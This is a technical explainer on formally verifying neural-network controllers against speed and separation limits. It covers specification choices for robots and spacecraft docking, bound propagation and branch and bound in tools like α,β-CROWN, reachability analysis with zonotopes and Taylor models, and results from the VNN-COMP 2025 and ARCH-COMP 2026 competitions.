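Mitsch and colleagues proved their conditions with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The proof keeps the constants as symbols, so it holds for any values an engineer inserts.

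With moving obstacles, the formula also has to define which collisions count. *Passive safety*, as Mitsch and colleagues call it, requires the robot to have stopped before any contact, but allows something to run into it. *Passive friendly safety* also requires the robot to leave the other party room to stop. If the other party is a forklift that travels at 3 m/s, reacts after 1 s and brakes at 2 m/s², this adds 5.25 m to the required separation.

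### Separation from people

The rule for industrial robots working near people has almost the same structure. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 whose content is now part of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2, requires a protective distance of at least

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

The first term is the distance a person walking at speed v_h covers while the robot reacts (T_r) and stops (T_s). The robot travels v_r T_r before braking and B while braking. C allows for a hand or arm reaching in before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the positions of the person and the robot. If the person's speed isn't measured, the specification sets v_h to 1.6 m/s towards the robot.

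Solving the separation rule for v_r gives a speed limit. For a robot that reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 4 m/s², with C and Z totalling 0.3 m, the limit is 0.88 m/s at a separation of 1 m. At 0.46 m or less, the robot must stand still.

### The docking limit

Researchers often test verification methods on a docking task with its own speed limit. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, write it as

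speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n × (distance - 10 m)

in metres per second. Here n = 0.001027 rad/s is the rate at which the chief circles the Earth, and docking takes place at 10 m. The limit is 0.2 m/s at that point and about 0.385 m/s at 100 m.

With 90 m left and a deceleration of 0.083 m/s², stopping distance alone would allow 3.9 m/s, ten times the docking limit. The slope of 2n comes from orbital mechanics. A deputy with its thrusters off can coast around the chief on a closed ellipse, which Dunlap and colleagues describe as a convenient parking orbit after a fault. If the ellipse lies in the chief's orbital plane, the deputy's speed at its closest point is exactly 2n times its distance. With a smaller slope, large parking orbits of this kind would break the speed limit.

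Other papers set different speed limits for the same task. Mandal and colleagues leave out the 10 m offset, which raises the limit at 100 m to 0.405 m/s. Dunlap and colleagues leave it out too and use a slope of 4n to allow for ellipses tilted out of the orbital plane, which raises the limit to 0.611 m/s. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) also leaves out the offset, but places the edge of the docking region at 20 m, where the limit is 0.241 m/s. It counts any arrival faster than 0.2 m/s as a crash, so a deputy can obey the limit throughout its approach and still crash. With the offset, the speed limit and the crash threshold agree at the docking distance.

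### What the formula has to settle

The formula should refer to the robot's true speed and let the speedometer reading differ from it by any amount up to a stated error. Suppose the delivery robot's speedometer reads 0.2 m/s too low. The controller then lets the true speed level off at 10.2 m/s while the reading approaches 10. A proof about the reading would succeed even though the robot breaks its limit. Mitsch and colleagues treat position the same way, and note that if the error bound holds only with some probability, so does the guarantee.

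A speed limit must specify what the speed is measured relative to. A drone with an airspeed of 20 m/s and a tailwind of 8 m/s crosses the ground at 28 m/s, so it would hit a building with nearly twice the kinetic energy it would have in still air. A limit meant to reduce crash damage should use ground speed, while one meant to protect the wings should use airspeed. In docking, the relevant speed is relative to the chief spacecraft, which is orbiting at about 7.4 km/s.

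The deputy starts at rest in Hamilton and colleagues' 2022 study and at up to 80% of the speed limit in the 2024 version. Mandal and colleagues reduced the starting distance from 150 m to 5 m to make verification easier, so a proof from 5 m wouldn't cover the approach before that point.

A starting state can also satisfy the speed limit when a crash is already unavoidable. A robot travelling at 10 m/s obeys a fixed cap of 10 m/s even if it is 5 m from a wall and needs 12.5 m to stop. The starting set should contain only states from which some sequence of commands keeps the machine within all its limits.

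Even a change in the formula can make a starting set invalid. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the docking limit without the offset. At the closest position in its starting set, the fastest start is 0.396 m/s, just under the limit of 0.403 m/s. With the 10 m offset, the limit there would be 0.383 m/s, and the deputy would exceed it before the controller had issued a command.

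**Disturbances.** On a downhill gradient of about 5%, gravity adds 0.5 m/s² to the delivery robot's acceleration, so its speed levels off at 10.5 m/s instead of 10 m/s. A proof for flat ground remains correct but doesn't apply to this slope. A proof that covers slopes needs a bound on how steep they can be. If the engineer sets that bound too high, it may include slopes on which no controller could keep the robot under the speed limit.

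**The time between updates.** A digital controller issues a command, holds it for a fixed interval, then issues another. The delivery robot's acceleration is constant during each interval, so its highest speed occurs at the beginning or end, and checking the speed at each update is enough. This shortcut can fail for limits that involve position. In a cruise-control task that Kresse and colleagues use, the controller updates every 0.1 s and can brake at 100 m/s². Suppose the car is 0.1 m behind another, closing at 5 m/s, and brakes fully. The calculated gap is 0.1 m again at the next update, but it is -2.5 cm halfway through the interval, which means the cars collided.

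Kresse and colleagues therefore require their limits to hold continuously. They divide each interval into 10 segments and enclose all the states in each segment. If this check finds a possible violation in an interval, they use 100 segments instead.

The time horizon T may be a fixed number of steps or unlimited, and the two cases need different proof methods. In Kresse and colleagues' docking task, the speed limit also stops applying once the deputy has safely entered the goal region, so behavior after contact needs a separate requirement.

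### The length of a velocity vector

In two dimensions, speed is the length of the velocity vector, √(v_x² + v_y²). Many neural network verifiers work with linear inequalities, which makes a speed limit hard to express. They can handle a ReLU because it consists of two straight pieces, but the velocities at a given speed form a circle, which no finite number of straight pieces can reproduce exactly.

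A limit on each axis is linear but covers the wrong region. If |v_x| and |v_y| may each reach V, the machine can travel diagonally at 1.41V. An octagon inside the circle, with its corners on it, is a better substitute. For a speed limit V, it consists of eight linear conditions,

v_x cos θ + v_y sin θ ≤ V cos 22.5°

with θ = 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°. Every velocity that meets all eight has a length of at most V, so a proof about the octagon carries over to the circle. The price is greatest at the middle of each side, where the permitted speed is V cos 22.5° = 0.924V, a loss of about 7.6%. As written, straight ahead is one of these worst directions. Turning the octagon by 22.5° puts a corner there instead, so a machine that mostly travels straight ahead loses almost nothing.

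More sides reduce the loss but give the verifier more conditions to check. Mandal and colleagues use 400 directions, which makes the loss about 0.003%. Because of symmetry, they can check only 101 of these directions by using the absolute values of the two components.

The engineer has to round the two lengths in the docking limit in opposite directions. Mandal and colleagues replace the speed with an estimate that is never too low and the distance with one that is never too high, so any state that passes also obeys the original limit. If each estimate uses only eight directions, the permitted speed at 100 m could fall by 11%, from 0.385 to 0.341 m/s. A second docking study, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), builds its linear approximation with OVERT, a tool for bounding nonlinear functions from above and below.

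### Common errors of specification

If the formula is wrong, the verifier may produce a valid proof of an unintended property, and only a different kind of check can reveal the error.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The limit refers to the measured speed | An independent sensor records speeding that the machine's own log doesn't contain |
| The starting set is too large | The verifier reports a violation at time zero, or from a state where full braking also fails |
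| The starting set is too small | Recorded missions begin outside it |
| The disturbance bound is too small | The machine breaks a "proven" limit on a hill or in wind |
| The disturbance bound is too large | Even a controller that always brakes fails the proof |
| The check covers only the control updates | A simulation with smaller time steps finds violations |
| The polygon lies outside the circle | Randomly chosen velocities pass the linear check but exceed the true limit |
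| Nothing requires the machine to arrive | A controller that never moves passes |
| A constant or unit is wrong | The formula implies braking or thrust that the hardware can't produce |

The cruise-control task illustrates the last row. It assumes braking at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so a closing speed of 63 m/s is acceptable with a 20 m gap. This is harmless in a benchmark for comparing repair methods, but a carmaker using a more realistic 8 m/s² would get a limit of 17.9 m/s.

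Dunlap and colleagues give a condition for the thrusters to be strong enough to keep the deputy within its distance-dependent speed limit, but it contains a units error. As printed, it compares a thrust in newtons with an acceleration, without dividing by the deputy's mass. Writing the units next to each term would have revealed this. At their maximum distance of 10 km, the required acceleration is 0.286 m/s². A thrust of 1 N accelerates the 12 kg deputy at only 0.083 m/s², yet it satisfies the printed condition because 1 is greater than 0.286. With the mass included, the condition holds out to about 2.9 km, so the error makes no difference at 100 m.

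## Checking the network on its own

A neural network verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet throughout the region. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The verifier returns a proof, a *counterexample* (an input that breaks the condition) or "unknown".

The delivery robot's limit applies to its speed, which is not an output of its network. But the plant is a single line of arithmetic, so an engineer can attach it to the network as one more layer. With the controller's formula in place of u, the next speed is

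v_next = v + 0.3 - 0.1 × max(0, v - 7)

and the verifier has to show that this is at most 10 for every v from 0 to 10. By hand, this takes two cases. Up to 7 m/s, the next speed is v + 0.3, which is at most 7.3. Above 7 m/s, it is 0.9v + 1, which is at most 10. Each further ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification methods differ mainly in how they avoid going through them all.

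### Exact encodings

Mixed-integer programming finds the largest or smallest value of a linear formula when some of the variables must be whole numbers. To use it here, an engineer gives each ReLU an output y and a switch s. The switch is 1 if the ReLU is active (it passes on a positive input) and 0 if it is inactive (it returns zero). For the robot, four inequalities tie these variables to the speed:

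y ≥ 0, y ≥ v - 7, y ≤ 3s, y ≤ v - 7s

When s = 0, the constraints force y = 0 and v ≤ 7. When s = 1, they force y = v - 7 and v ≥ 7. The solver finds that the largest value of v + 0.3 - 0.1y is exactly 10. The constants 3 and 7 come from the range of v - 7, which runs from -7 to 3. The engineer therefore needs a range for the input of every ReLU before writing the program, and narrower ranges usually make the program faster to solve.

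A satisfiability solver searches for a counterexample, which here is a speed between 0 and 10 m/s from which the next speed exceeds 10. The solver assumes a state for one ReLU, derives what follows, and backtracks when its assumptions contradict each other. If every combination of ReLU states leads to a contradiction, there is no counterexample and the property holds. NeuralSAT, a current verifier of this type, also records which combinations caused a contradiction so that it doesn't try them again.

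Both methods are sound and complete for ReLU networks if the arithmetic is exact. Networks with smooth functions such as the sigmoid have no finite set of linear cases, so switches can't represent them exactly.

### What NP-completeness implies

As Everett notes, the exact problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". "Does any input in this region break the condition?" is in NP because a computer can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. It is NP-complete because a computer can also quickly translate every other question in NP into it. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore give a fast way to solve thousands of hard problems in scheduling, routing and logic. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

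The translation is short enough to show. The standard hard problem, 3-SAT, is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the ReLU

max(0, 1 - a - (1 - b) - c)

is 0 when at least one part of the clause is true and 1 when none is. One such ReLU per clause checks the whole list. The inputs could still take values between 0 and 1, so the network also computes a - max(0, 2a - 1) for each variable, which is zero only at a = 0 and a = 1. Finding an input for which all these quantities are zero solves the logic problem.

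The theorem means that no complete verifier can be guaranteed to always finish quickly. A particular network may still be easy to verify, and the theorem sets no limit on the size of network that can be verified. It also applies only to exact answers, so a sound method that sometimes returns "unknown" can be fast on every network.

Some verifiers do well even on moderate-sized logic problems translated into networks. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that three of the seven tools solved all 100 networks made from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Three others solved between 18 and 59.

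### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, a satisfiability solver for ReLU networks that extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex first lets the input and output of each ReLU vary independently, then repairs the ReLUs whose values don't match. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after repeated repairs fail, so it avoids examining most of the cases.

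Its main test was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible turn advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The paper defines ten properties, one of which requires that the network not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

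Researchers now check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, each check was limited to 116 seconds, and three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. Part of the improvement is due to faster hardware, including graphics processors, rather than better algorithms. Checking these networks has become routine enough for MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* to present it as a worked example for engineers.

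### Bound propagation

Most of the leading tools now start with bounds instead of an exact encoding. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes each layer's range of values from the previous layer's range. For the robot, v lies between 0 and 10, so v - 7 lies between -7 and 3, and both the ReLU's output and the command u lie between 0 and 3. The highest next speed these ranges allow is 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 10.3 m/s, so the proof fails.

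This is a false alarm. The calculation combines the highest speed with the strongest acceleration, but the network never commands 3 m/s² at 10 m/s. Interval bounds lose the connection between speed and acceleration because they keep only the two ends of each range.

Linear bounds preserve more of it by carrying the input along as a variable. Li and colleagues explain the method in their tutorial on α,β-CROWN. If a ReLU's input z can lie anywhere between -p and q, with p and q positive, two straight lines enclose its output:

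αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ q(z + p)/(p + q)

The slope α of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1. A *stable* ReLU, whose input is always positive or always negative over the whole region, needs no such approximation because it is a single straight line there.

The verifier works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with one of its two lines. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the ReLU's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. When it reaches the input, it has a linear formula that is never below the true output. The maximum of a linear formula over a box is at a corner, so it is easy to compute. The pass takes about as long as one backward pass in training. The verifier gets the ranges -p to q by applying the same procedure to the earlier part of the network.

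In the formula for v_next, the ReLU has a coefficient of -0.1, so an upper bound on the next speed needs the lower line. With slope 0, the line is zero everywhere and

v_next ≤ v + 0.3

which reaches 10.3 at v = 10. The proof fails again. With slope 1, the line is v - 7 and

v_next ≤ v + 0.3 - 0.1(v - 7) = 0.9v + 1

which reaches 10.0 at v = 10. The proof succeeds, although neither the network nor the method has changed.

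For any slope α, the bound is 10.3 - 0.3α. The best choice is 1, though this isn't obvious in advance. Slope 1 approximates the ReLU poorly at low speeds, where the robot has plenty of room, but it is exact near 10 m/s, where the limit matters. Picking the line closest to the ReLU on average would be a reasonable rule, but the proof would fail because the rule would choose slope 0. The area between the line and the ReLU is 4.5 with slope 0 and 24.5 with slope 1.

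A bad slope also hides differences between controllers. The faulty controller from the coverage example, u = 3 - 0.5 × max(0, v - 7), breaks the limit, but with slope 0 it gets the same bound as the correct controller, 10.3 m/s. With slope 1 its bound is 10.15 m/s, the speed it reaches from 10 m/s.

In a larger network, the verifier must choose a slope for every unstable ReLU, and the best value of each can depend on the others. Modern verifiers therefore adjust the slopes by following the gradient of the bound, much as training adjusts weights. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the search at any point.

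### Branch and bound

Even with the best slopes, the bounds may be too loose to decide the question. The verifier can then split the region into smaller pieces and bound each one separately. Smaller pieces give tighter lines, and more of the ReLUs become stable.

The robot's proof succeeds this way even with the slope fixed at 0:

| Speeds covered | Bound on the next speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
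| 0 to 10 m/s | 10.3 m/s | Split |
| 0 to 5 m/s | 5.3 m/s | Proved |
| 5 to 10 m/s | 10.3 m/s | Split |
| 5 to 7.5 m/s | 7.8 m/s | Proved |
| 7.5 to 10 m/s | 10.0 m/s | Proved |

In the last piece the ReLU is always active, so the bound is exact.

With several inputs, the verifier also has to choose which one to split. Halving the widest range is simple, but it wastes effort if that input hardly affects the output. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply each input's width by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and split the input with the largest product. Everett describes a way to avoid unnecessary splits, in which the verifier first runs the network on random inputs to find a range of outputs that occur. It then stops splitting any piece whose bounds lie within that range, because splitting it further can't improve the overall result.

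Splitting inputs works well for a controller that takes a few measurements, but a small colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. For networks with that many inputs, verifiers split an unstable ReLU into its active and inactive cases. An exact solver makes the same split, but a good bound can settle a large group of cases at once.

α,β-CROWN combines these techniques, and its name refers to two of them. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, while β refers to the method that includes the chosen ReLU states in the bounds. A typical run has three stages:

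1. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients towards worse outputs.
2. If it finds none, it computes bounds once for the whole region.
3. If these are inconclusive, it runs branch and bound until it reaches an answer or the time limit.

A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at the same time. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, presents a recent addition that uses the linear bounds to cut away parts of a piece that need no further checking. The developers report that this more than halved the running time for some proofs of stability.

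| Method | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming or satisfiability solving | Yes, in exact arithmetic | Yes, for ReLU networks |
| Interval bounds | Yes | No |
| Linear bounds, with or without adjustable slopes | Yes | No |
| Linear bounds with splits on ReLU states | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks, if an exact linear solver handles the final cases |
| Linear bounds with splits on inputs | Yes | Not always, because a property that holds with no margin may need endless splitting |
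| Gradient search or random sampling | No, if it treats finding nothing as a proof | No |

### Results from VNN-COMP

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared tools every year since 2020. Organisers run the tools on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each instance (one network with one property). The seventh competition was due to take place on 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon, where the organisers would finalise and present the results, according to Wooding (2026) in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*. The sixth, in 2025, has a full published report.

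α,β-CROWN won in 2025, as it had every year since 2021. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the regular track, or 95%. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437 and PyRAT third with 2,092. The total gives a lot of weight to one benchmark, which has 1,080 instances on just two small text classifiers. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080. Without that benchmark, its share is 92%.

The table lists results for the winner on networks of different kinds. The first four benchmarks come from control or aviation.

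| Benchmark | Network's task | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| LinearizeNN | Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
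| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| ViT | Image classification with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is about 1,800 times the size of the larger ViT network, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGGNet16 instance and only 62.5% of those for ViT. Some of the VGGNet16 properties let only a single pixel vary, which leaves most of the network nearly constant. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The ViT benchmark excludes instances that a basic version of CROWN could verify easily, so the 62.5% covers only the harder cases.

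Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that fewer of its ReLUs are stable, without changing its outputs. α,β-CROWN settled 171 of the benchmark's 220 instances, and some of the 220 were derived from ACAS Xu networks. Conversely, a designer can make a controller easier to verify by training it to have more stable ReLUs.

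The taxiing benchmark has only four inputs, although its controller reads camera images, because a second network generates those images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Having so few inputs makes the proof manageable, but the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, and a real camera could produce others.

These results somewhat favour α,β-CROWN, because its team proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks. But they still support using such tools on controllers that take a handful of measurements as input and have up to a few thousand parameters. For a network that takes raw images as input, whether verification succeeds depends heavily on how much of the image is allowed to change.

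### Rounding and deployed code

The proofs so far treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10 are about one millionth apart. The robot's bound is exactly 10.0, which leaves no room for even that small an error. A verifier that rounds in the wrong direction could accept a network that just exceeds the limit or reject one that just meets it. A carefully built tool rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers claim it is sound in floating-point arithmetic.

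In 2025, unlike in earlier competitions, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another because the machines rounded differently. They therefore scored the competition twice, first requiring an exact violation when they reran each counterexample, then allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

Switching from the exact rule to the tolerant rule exposed many wrong verdicts. SoundnessBench contains 50 instances with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof of them is wrong. CORA claimed 18 proofs and NeuralSAT 12. The exact rule awarded points for all 30, while the tolerant rule penalised them. On CIFAR-100, the tolerant rule also rejected 19 of the 190 proofs claimed by NNV, a tool that includes a method with only probabilistic guarantees for large networks. α,β-CROWN had no wrong verdicts under either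 rule, but its own team proposed both benchmarks.

Some such errors may have causes other than rounding. SoundnessBench treats a false proof on its benchmark as a likely sign of a bug in the verifier. An applicant who wants certification credit for a proof therefore has to show that the tool is trustworthy. In the long term, the organisers aim to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would leave much less software to trust.

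A sound verifier can still prove something about a network that differs from the one the robot runs. Engineers who convert a network for an on-board computer often *quantise* it, storing its numbers with fewer digits. Suppose the robot's code rounds the measured speed down to a multiple of 0.5 m/s. At 9.99 m/s the network receives 9.5 and commands 0.5 m/s² instead of 0.01, so the next speed is 10.04 m/s, which exceeds the robot's limit even though the original proof is correct.

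One remedy is to include the largest possible rounding error in the proof. Here, rounding can raise the command by at most 0.5 m/s², which adds 0.05 m/s to the next speed. If the designer changes the constant 3 in the controller to 2.5, the exact bound falls to 9.95 m/s, which leaves just enough room for that error, but without rounding errors the robot then settles at 9.5 m/s instead of 10.

Another remedy is to verify the quantised network itself, and some researchers have included fixed-point arithmetic in proofs about the closed loop. VNN-COMP has a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with weights or signals restricted to -1 and 1. In 2025, only α,β-CROWN had results for it, finding counterexamples for 43 of the 45 instances and proving none safe. These results show that a tool can find faults in heavily quantised networks, but they give little evidence that it can prove such networks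 safe.

### Output bounds and later states

For speeds from 0 to 10 m/s, the robot's network always commands an acceleration between 0 and 3 m/s². A verifier can prove this without any information about the plant, but the result doesn't prove that the robot stays within its speed limit. A controller that always commanded 3 m/s² would satisfy the same bounds, and it would take the robot from 10 to 13 m/s in one second.

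The ACAS Xu properties have the same limitation. They restrict which advisory the network gives in certain situations. Whether the two aircraft then avoid each other depends on how the advised aircraft responds, what the other aircraft does and which advisories follow.

VNN-COMP mainly tests properties of this kind. In their report on ARCH-COMP, another 2026 competition, Sasaki and colleagues contrast them with that competition's category for the behaviour of complete closed loops. The two can overlap, since an engineer can include a plant model in the network, as in the Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU benchmarks. The robot's bound of 10.0 m/s also takes the plant into account, but it covers only one 0.1 s update. To cover a whole delivery, the verifier has to account for each new speed being fed back into the controller.

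## Proving the speed limit over a fixed time

A verifier can extend a one-step bound to a longer stretch of driving by using the set of possible speeds after each step as the input to the next. This is called *reachability analysis*, and it gives a worst-case guarantee up to a chosen time, the horizon.

### One update at a time

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, set out the loop that most tools use:

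1. Enclose all the starting states in a simple set, such as a box.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give for any state in the set.
3. Push the set through the plant model for one control interval, allowing any command within those bounds. This produces one or more sets, known as *flowpipes*, that cover every moment between the two updates.
4. Compare the flowpipes with the limit.
5. Take the set at the end of the interval as the new starting set, and repeat from step 2 until the horizon.

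Suppose the delivery robot starts between 7 and 8 m/s. Its network commands an acceleration between 2 and 3 m/s², so the next speed is between 7.2 and 8.3 m/s. The speed changes at a constant rate between updates, so the flowpipe for the first 0.1 s runs from 7 to 8.3 m/s. That is under the limit, and the loop repeats with 7.2 to 8.3 m/s as the starting range. When the motion between updates is curved, many tools approximate it with a polynomial in time and add a bound on the error.

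A flowpipe can cross the limit even if no actual run does, so CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, simulates random runs before it attempts a proof. If one of them breaks the limit, CORA repeats the set calculation for that run alone, because simulations have small numerical errors.

Wang and colleagues point out that whether a nonlinear closed loop can reach a given state is undecidable, which means no program can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs. A sound tool for nonlinear closed loops therefore can't also be complete, unlike a tool for a ReLU network alone.

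### Why the enclosures grow

Between 7 and 10 m/s the robot's command is 10 - v, so a faster robot accelerates less and the possible speeds draw together. Plain intervals show the opposite:

| Update | True range (m/s) | Width | Interval enclosure (m/s) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 8 | 1.0 | 7 to 8 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 7.3 to 8.2 | 0.9 | 7.2 to 8.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 7.57 to 8.38 | 0.81 | 7.37 to 8.58 | 1.21 |
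| 9 | 8.84 to 9.23 | 0.39 | 7.85 to 10.21 | 2.36 |

As in the one-step check, intervals lose the link between speed and command. The enclosure therefore becomes 10% wider at every update, while the true range becomes 10% narrower. At the ninth update, after 0.9 s, the enclosure passes 10 m/s, which is a false alarm.

With two or more states, boxes also grow when the plant rotates the set. If a square turns by 45°, an upright box around it must be 1.41 times as wide. After eight such turns the true square is back where it started, but a box redrawn at every turn is 16 times as wide. This *wrapping effect* matters for pendulums and orbiting spacecraft, because their motion continually rotates the set of possible positions and speeds.

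### Sets that keep the link

A *zonotope* describes a set by a centre and a list of symbols, each of which can take any value from -1 to 1. For the robot, one symbol β is enough:

speed = 7.5 + 0.5β

command = 10 - speed = 2.5 - 0.5β

next speed = speed + 0.1 × command = 7.75 + 0.45β

The last line is the exact range, 7.3 to 8.2 m/s. The same β appears in the speed and the command with opposite signs, so part of it cancels. Rotation only changes the coefficients, so a rotated square stays a square.

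Zonotopes lose some of the link when the plant is nonlinear. For example, braking distance depends on the square of the speed, which contains β². An ordinary zonotope has to replace β² with a new, unrelated symbol, but a *polynomial zonotope*, which CORA uses, can keep β² and therefore describe curved sets.

A *Taylor model* instead represents the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that contains the remaining error. For a robot that starts at speed v₀, the speed is 0.9v₀ + 1 after one update and 0.81v₀ + 1.9 after two. The error interval is zero here because the network's output is linear in speed between 7 and 8 m/s.

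If the robot may start anywhere between 6 and 8 m/s, the range includes the bend in the ReLU at 7 m/s, so the polynomial can no longer be exact. With z = v - 7, the line 0.5z + 0.25 stays within 0.25 of max(0, z). Wang and colleagues' method can also use a curve, (z + 1)²/4 - 0.125, which stays within 0.125. The bound on the next speed is 8.25 m/s with the line and 8.225 m/s with the curve, compared with a true maximum of 8.2 m/s and an interval bound of 8.3 m/s. Wrapping can still widen the error intervals, so POLAR-Express carries the errors through the network's layers as symbols and converts them to intervals at the end.

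Wang and colleagues tested how much the link matters on 30 tasks. Their baseline joined two strong tools, α,β-CROWN for the network and Flow* for the plant, but passed only ranges between them. It settled two tasks, both by showing a violation, while POLAR-Express settled all 30. On a cruise-control task, the baseline ran for 30 minutes without an answer, and POLAR-Express finished in under 3 s. Wang and colleagues developed POLAR-Express and chose the tasks themselves, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. CORA settled 25 of the tasks, so representations other than Taylor models can also work.

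The comparison also exposed a soundness problem in CORA. On a quadrotor task, the sets it computed at the time did not contain the simulated runs, so they were not over-approximations. Plotting simulations over the computed sets is an easy way to catch such errors, but a plot that shows no errors doesn't prove that the tool is sound.

### The cost of splitting

A tool can also divide the starting set and follow each piece separately, but with plain intervals this doesn't help the robot much. The false alarm comes at update 9 with one piece, update 19 with ten and update 30 with a hundred. Each tenfold increase in work delays the alarm by only about a second, because every piece still grows by 10% per update.

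The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of uncertain states. Cutting the ranges of six states into four parts each gives 4,096 pieces. Splitting is more effective with zonotopes or Taylor models, whose errors shrink quickly as the pieces get smaller.

### Results from ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, with a category for closed loops that contain neural networks. Its organisers call it a friendly competition and don't rank the tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give results for four tools on 12 benchmarks:

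- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes.
- CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models from Flow*. These are nearly the same parts as in Wang and colleagues' baseline, but CROWN-Reach keeps the bounds as functions of the state.
- immrax uses intervals and polytopes (sets with flat sides), and runs on graphics processors.
- JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network.

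The table shows most of the benchmarks. A time means the tool proved the property, "no proof" means its enclosure was too loose, and a dash means the report lists no result. Network sizes are written as hidden layers × units per layer.

| Task | States | Network | Updates (horizon) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 (5 s) | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
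| Quadrotor altitude | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 (5 s) | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | No proof |
| Docking speed | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 (40 s) | No proof | – | – | No proof |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 (3 s) | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | Conflicting | 7.2 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 (10 s) | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | – | 7.1 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 (6 s) | 412 s | 135 s | – | No proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 (6 s) | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
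| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | Not stated | 20 (1 s) | No proof | 67 s | – | 825 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Not stated | 500 (10 s) | Smaller start only | No proof | – | – |
| Airplane | 12 | Not stated | 20 (2 s) | Violation | Violation | – | Violation |

Some benchmarks include several controllers or starting conditions, making 23 instances in all. At least one tool settled 21 of them, with 14 proofs and 7 violations. Eight of the 23 concern an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for which the tools used a fixed rule for how the pilot accelerates. The three proofs for this system therefore don't cover every pilot response that the benchmark allows.

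The times are only a rough guide to the tools' relative speed, because each team chose its own settings for each benchmark. immrax also solved a different problem, since it models the network as updating its command continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each command until the next update. As a result, immrax found a violation of a single-pendulum property that three other tools proved. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in their table but as a proof in the text.

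#### Cruise control

In this benchmark a car follows another that suddenly brakes at about 2 m/s². The six states are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The distance D between them must stay at or above 10 m plus 1.4 s times the follower's speed, which is the same as a speed limit that falls with distance:

v ≤ (D - 10 m) ÷ 1.4 s

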